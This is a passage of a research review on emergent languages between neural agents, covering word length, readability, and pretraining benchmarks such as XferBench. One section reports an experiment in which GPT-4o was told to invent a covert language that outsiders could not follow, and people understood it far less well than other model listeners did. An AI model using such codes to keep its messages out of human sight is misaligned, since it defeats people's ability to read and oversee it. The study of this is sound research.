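Both main papers on word length present their results as a step towards agents that can talk with people, though neither team tested its codes on people. Chaabouni and colleagues argue that anyone who wants such agents should look for and counteract unnatural biases, such as the one towards long messages. Rita and colleagues write that emergent languages should have many of the properties of natural language to make interaction with people easier.

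Short messages take less time to read and less memory to hold, so an efficient code is plausibly easier to process for people who already know it. This is the most direct argument that human-like statistics make a code readable, but short messages don't help anyone work out what they mean.

Human-like statistics might indirectly make a code more readable. Both papers cite a 2001 model by the linguist Simon Kirby as evidence that efficient encoding is connected with regularity and compositional structure. According to *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, people learn compositional languages faster, and those who have learned one tend to invent the same expressions for new meanings even if they have never met. If efficient codes were usually compositional too, they would be easier to learn and extend.

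But brevity may just as well make a code less structured. Naming a colour and a shape separately takes at least two symbols, while an arbitrary name for the combination can take one. In the basic version of Rodríguez Luna and colleagues' picture game, the pressure that shortened messages also lowered accuracy on new combinations. Many of the most frequent English verb forms, such as *was* and *went*, are short and irregular. The 1,000 inputs in the abbreviation game have no inner structure, so the codes that came closest to human word lengths had no parts of meaning to express.

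### Swapping words of equal length

Suppose that someone pairs every English word at random with another word of the same length and swaps the two throughout the language. Some of the pairs might be:

| Word | Swapped with |
|---|---|
| the | fig |
| dog | tax |
| bit | hot |
| man | bus |
| near | soup |
| old | why |
| bridge | candle |

"The dog bit the man near the old bridge" then becomes "Fig tax hot fig bus soup fig why candle". Both sentences average 3.4 letters per word. *Fig* replaces *the* as the most common word in English, and both have three letters. Every meaning keeps its frequency and the length of its name, so the frequency-weighted mean length and the result of the randomisation test stay the same. Word frequencies also still follow Zipf's law, but an English reader can no longer understand the text.

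The optimal code is another example, one that doesn't involve English. With 40 symbols, the inputs ranked 2 to 40 in frequency get the 39 messages of length 2. There are 39! ways to assign them, a number with 47 digits, and all of them give the same frequency-weighted mean length. All these codes obey the law perfectly, but someone who had learned one of them could read almost none of the others.

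Message length gives a small clue to a stranger who knows how common each input is. A message of length 1 must mean the most common input. For length 2 the best guess is the second most common, and for length 3 it is the forty-first. Guessing this way would be right in about 20% of rounds, compared with 13% for always guessing the most common input. The same kind of clue helped more in Bullard and colleagues' experiments with simulated bodies, but the agents there had only five meanings to tell apart.

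A stranger who could watch many rounds would do better to count how often each message appears than to look at its length. The message that appears in 13% of rounds probably means the input that appears in 13% of rounds. Counting works equally well on the anti-efficient code, provided that each input has its own message, so the law of abbreviation doesn't help with this method. Counting becomes unreliable for rare inputs, because their frequencies are too close together to distinguish without an enormous number of rounds.

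A patient codebreaker with enough swapped text could probably recover the English. The replacements still follow English word order, so *fig* would keep turning up in front of nouns, and the codebreaker knows what English sentences tend to be about. The codebreaker would have no such context for messages in the signalling game.

### Good practice for a language model

If a language model first practises on an artificial language, it may pick up habits that help it with a human one, such as keeping track of what came several words earlier. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *XferBench*, turned this into a test of how human-like an emergent code is:

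1. Train a small language model with about 65 million parameters on 15 million symbols of the code, repeating the messages if there are too few.
2. Erase the embedding layers, which hold what the model has learned about each individual symbol, and keep the rest.
3. Train the model on 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia text in a human language.
4. Measure how well it predicts new text in that language.
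5. Repeat the last two steps for ten languages, including Basque, Japanese and Urdu, and average the results.

The score is a cross-entropy, the average surprisal of the new text, so lower is better. Scores ranged from about 5.2, which is equivalent to choosing among about 180 equally likely tokens, to about 5.5, which is equivalent to choosing among about 240.

Models that had practised on human languages scored best. The best emergent code, from a game in which the listener picks the right object out of six, came next. Most other emergent codes scored about the same as two artificial languages made of nested brackets. Models with no practice did worse, and models that had practised on random symbols did worst.

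Because of the second step, the score doesn't depend on what individual symbols mean. If one renames all the symbols of an emergent code, the model starts its human-language training in essentially the same state. The benchmark also uses only the messages, not the inputs they describe, which Boldt and Mortensen acknowledge as a limitation. If all inputs are equally common, shuffling the messages among them would not change the text's statistics.

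The bracket languages show how far practice value can go without any meaning. In these, each symbol opens a bracket and has to appear again later to close it, with other pairs nested inside. Boldt and Mortensen also trained models on several of the same languages before teaching them to translate English into French. They scored the translations by how many short strings of letters they shared with a reference translation, where higher is better:

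| Practice material | All layers trained on translation | Only embedding layers trained on translation |
|---|---|---|
| French | 47.8 | 31.4 |
| Chinese | 47.5 | 22.2 |
| Best emergent code | 47.7 | 24.7 |
| Nested brackets with human symbol frequencies | 47.5 | 10.5 |
| Random symbols | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| None | 11.4 | 4.3 |

When the whole model could adapt, pretraining on meaningless brackets helped it translate into French as much as pretraining on French did. When most of the model was kept fixed, brackets helped much less than human languages, but the emergent code still did slightly better than Chinese. So a model seems to learn something from the emergent code that it doesn't learn from brackets. But nobody could read the code, and its score is not evidence that anyone could.

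A readable code might even score badly. A code for objects with 12 attributes, each with 8 possible values, could have one word for every value. Anyone with a list of the 96 words and their meanings could read every message. But if all values are equally common, all 96 words are too. Boldt and Mortensen warn that such a code could be very poor practice material, since random text with equally common symbols was worse than no practice at all. The comparison is not exact, because a code that always names the attributes in the same order has a structure that random text lacks.

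Some evidence also suggests that the score reflects more than surface statistics. Two of the emergent codes came from games with the same alphabet size and maximum message length. One pair of networks succeeded in more than 95% of rounds, while the other, which had to reconstruct the whole object, almost never got every attribute right. The successful pair's code scored significantly better, but communicative success may not be the reason, because the games also differed in difficulty and in what the listener had to do.

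### The search for the most human-like code

In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) searched for the code that scored best on a benchmark of how human-like a code is. The codes came from a plain signalling game in which the listener picks the right object from several candidates. They varied ten settings, including alphabet size, message length, the numbers of attributes and wrong candidates, network size and learning rate. A search program used the scores of earlier runs to choose promising settings for the next. The four main searches took 1,171 runs in total, which they scored on Danish alone to save time.

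In the best run, the agents described objects with 11 attributes, and the listener had to pick out the right object from among 23 wrong candidates. The agents had 9,721 symbols available and sent messages of 16 symbols. Boldt and Mortensen recommend an alphabet of about 10,000 symbols, of which the best codes use about 1,000. Only one of eight systems in their earlier collection of emergent codes used more than 70 different symbols. They also recommend larger networks, longer training and more varied objects than most studies use.

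The three best codes scored better than every earlier emergent code the researchers tested, and better than Hindi. The comparison with Hindi is unfair because of how the benchmark splits text into tokens. The same text becomes 2.1 million tokens in Hindi, 900,000 in French and 470,000 in Mandarin. The model trains on a fixed number of tokens, so it sees less than half as much Hindi text as French. When the researchers changed the splitting method in an informal check, the three languages scored about the same. In the main comparison, the new codes scored well below the other human languages.

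These record-holding codes lack the statistics that this line of research began with. Their messages could vary in length, but training with GRUs pushed every message to the maximum, without any special effort to make messages long. The objects were all equally common, so message length couldn't have tracked frequency anyway. The codes also lack the long tail of rare words that Zipf's law of word frequencies describes. Many symbols have similar frequencies, and then the frequencies drop sharply to almost zero.

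The LazImpa code would probably have the opposite problem. Rita and colleagues compared its symbols to letters, while the benchmark treats the symbols of an emergent code much like words. With an alphabet of 40, a symbol picked at random from the messages has at most 5.3 bits of entropy. Most human texts in the benchmark have about 11 bits per token, and low entropy went with poor scores. Neither benchmark paper appears to have tested a code trained with a length penalty, but the code that best matches human word lengths would be unlikely to get the highest score.

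### What entropy and task success explain

Boldt and Mortensen found that codes with higher entropy tended to be better practice material. In 411 runs with randomly chosen settings, the correlation between entropy and the score was −0.57, which is negative because lower scores are better. There also seemed to be a limit on how good a score could be at any given entropy. Their explanation is that a model can learn to predict a varied text only if its practice material was varied too.

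High entropy isn't enough, however. Codes found by searching for the highest entropy instead of the best score were good but clearly worse than the best ones. Random symbols have the highest entropy their alphabet allows, yet they came last in the 2024 comparison.

Codes that worked better in the game also tended to get better (lower) scores, with a correlation of −0.40. Boldt and Mortensen take this as support for an assumption behind the whole field, that codes become realistic partly because networks need them to communicate. Success and entropy also had a correlation of 0.57, so either one's correlation with the score could be due to the other. Boldt and Mortensen do not report a check for this, but their figures allow one. Holding entropy constant shrinks the correlation between success and the score to about −0.11, while holding success constant leaves the correlation between entropy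 and the score at about −0.45. So successful codes may be better practice mainly because telling many objects apart requires varied messages. This weakens the claim that communication itself makes a code human-like, although the calculation assumes linear relationships, which the apparent limit on scores makes doubtful.

The researchers also compared emergent codes with artificial languages generated by fixed rules. Emergent and human languages tended to have about as little entropy as their scores allowed, while the rule-based languages often had much more. The game's training doesn't reward this, so nobody built in the resemblance between emergent and human languages. The researchers offer no theory of why it happens. Swapping the meanings of all the symbols would change neither entropy nor length.

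### Starting from English

Starting from a pretrained model is an easier way to get a readable code, because the model has already learned what English words mean. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* tested whether models that process both text and images keep to those meanings when they have a reason to be brief. The speaker saw ten images and had to identify one to a listener that saw the same ten in a different order. In one condition, the speaker described the image in ordinary English. In another, the instructions told it to first invent an efficient language for those images.

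With 10 characters per flag, GPT-4o reached an accuracy of 0.89 in the new language, against 0.79 in English, when listeners knew about the new language. When the researchers gave the invented descriptions to a listener that didn't know about it and read them as ordinary English, accuracy fell by an average of 0.10 to 0.15 for flags and 0.30 to 0.40 for pictures of simple geometric objects. If the average loss for flags also applies at 10 characters, the uninformed listener would score about 0.74 to 0.79, no better than with English.

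GPT-4o's invented languages averaged 10.6 entries for sets of 10 images, so the model was close to giving each image its own name. A reader would have to learn a new list for every set.

The researchers then asked 15 people to act as listeners, without telling them anything about the invented languages. The speaker was always GPT-4o, and a random guess would be right 10% of the time. A third condition told the speaker to use a covert language that outsiders could not follow:

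| Listener | English, up to five words | Efficient language, one word | Covert language, up to five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Average of four models | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

People's accuracy halved with the efficient language, but they also got one word instead of five, which would have made English harder too. In the paper's other flag experiments, GPT-4o scored 0.94 with five English words and 0.78 with one, so length alone could explain much of GPT-4o's drop from 0.97 to 0.71 with the efficient language. A fair test would also give people one-word descriptions in English. The covert language avoids this problem because its descriptions had the same length limit as the English ones, and people did even worse with it. But the model was trying to be obscure, so we can't learn much about brevity from that result.

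People still did much better than chance with the efficient language, probably because the model built many of its new words from English ones. A coined word is readable to the extent that it keeps recognisable pieces of a language the reader knows. The model named a flag with a triangle and a sunburst *Trianglora*. For photographs it coined *Snowswoop* and *Florvase*, which are easy to guess once the reader sees the candidates. Other words, such as *Varok* and *Zylo*, give no clue to their meaning.

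GPT-4o had a larger advantage over people with the efficient language (0.28) than with English (0.12). Another copy of GPT-4o had invented the words, which may have helped it guess their meanings. This makes a language model a poor substitute for a person when researchers want to know whether a code is readable. Newer, more capable models might invent more readable words, or they might widen the gap.

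Brevity and readability conflict here because a shorter message depends more on what speaker and listener already share. In the medical game by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, *@L12gA* worked only because both models used the same convention. Human abbreviations work the same way. *Bus* is useful to people who know it, but a stranger couldn't work out its meaning from its three letters. The law of abbreviation describes vocabularies that whole communities already know. It makes them less effort to use, but not easy for newcomers to understand.

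### Tying words to their meanings

A more direct way to make a code readable is to train the speaker to make its messages more like human language. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) had a speaker describe a photograph, using a vocabulary of 10,000 symbols, to a listener that had to find it among 128. They proposed two ways to bring the speaker's messages closer to English.

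The first uses a language model trained on human text as a message prior. The speaker loses points for word sequences to which the language model assigns low probability, so "a red bus on the street" scores better than "bus street the a on". Ueda and Taniguchi's later prior uses the same mathematics, but the listener learns this prior from the speaker's messages, so it contains nothing from any human language.

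Havrylov and Titov acknowledge that the speaker could send good English in which *red* doesn't refer to anything red. The language model scores the sentence without taking the photograph as input. If all photographs are equally common, one could shuffle the sentences among them and train the listener on the new assignment, and the sum of the prior term and the game's loss would be exactly the same.

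A network would have difficulty learning a random assignment, and the language-model prior could rule out some of the simpler mistakes. If the speaker consistently swapped *red* and *blue*, it would describe blue tomatoes and red skies, and the language model would assign low probability to those descriptions. A swap of *cat* and *dog* would be much harder to detect, because people write similar things about both. The prior is therefore a weak constraint on meaning, and it works best for words that appear in very different contexts.

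The second proposal is to train the speaker on human-written photo captions as well as on the game. The speaker is then penalized if it calls a red bus blue, however natural the sentence sounds. This constrains meaning directly, but it requires human descriptions of the kind of thing the agents will talk about. It also gives up part of the original aim, since the speaker learns these words from people instead of inventing them.

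With pretrained models, the language model is the speaker instead of a separate term in the loss. The flag study shows that such a speaker starts with English meanings but doesn't necessarily keep to them. The same paper describes a 2025 study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, in which people and large language models developed vocabularies together. Mixed pairs arrived at conventions closer to human ones. A human partner constrains meaning directly, because a word the person can't learn or remember won't help the pair.

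Researchers can also change the game so that only human-like distinctions are useful. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), the speaker and listener saw two photographs, and the speaker sent a single symbol to indicate one of them. Some speakers succeeded in 99% of rounds with only two symbols, which corresponded roughly to living and non-living things, so winning the game doesn't require a human-like vocabulary.

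To discourage the networks from relying on details such as brightness, Lazaridou and colleagues then showed the speaker and listener different photographs of the same kinds of thing. If the target was a dog, the speaker might see a Chihuahua and the listener a Boston terrier. The researchers grouped objects by the symbol that the speaker used for them most often, and measured the share of objects that belonged to the most common category in their group, such as mammals or weapons. In the four set-ups that allow a comparison, this share rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. But its lead over the share expected from random grouping shrank in three of the four, in one case from 15 points to 7. The idea is sound, but these figures are weak evidence that using different photographs made the symbols more meaningful.

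That paper also included an online experiment on whether people could partly interpret the symbols. Researchers in this field rarely run such tests and usually measure human-likeness with statistics.

We can use the swapping argument to sort the pressures discussed so far. The test is whether training would penalize a change in what a finished code's messages mean, if the listener knew about the change. One change shuffles whole messages among equally common inputs, and the other swaps two words of equal length, like *red* and *tan*, wherever they occur.

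| Pressure | Shuffled messages | Two words swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Success with unrelated inputs | no penalty | no penalty |
| Length cost | no penalty | no penalty |
| Impatient listener | no penalty | no penalty |
| Language model as message prior | no penalty | sometimes a penalty |
| Regular resetting of networks | harder to learn | no penalty |
| Different photographs of the same kind of thing | penalty | no penalty |
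| Training on human captions | penalty | penalty |
| Human partner who relies on English | penalty | penalty |

Penalizing long messages and using the impatient listener produce the law of abbreviation, but they affect only the form of messages. Resetting networks and varying the photographs affect how messages relate to meanings, and could make a code easier for a person to learn from a dictionary or examples. Only human captions and human partners give words the meanings they have in human language, such as *red* for the color red.

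These last two would also make the code follow the law of abbreviation, because a speaker that learns its words from people also learns the lengths of those words, and common English words are short.
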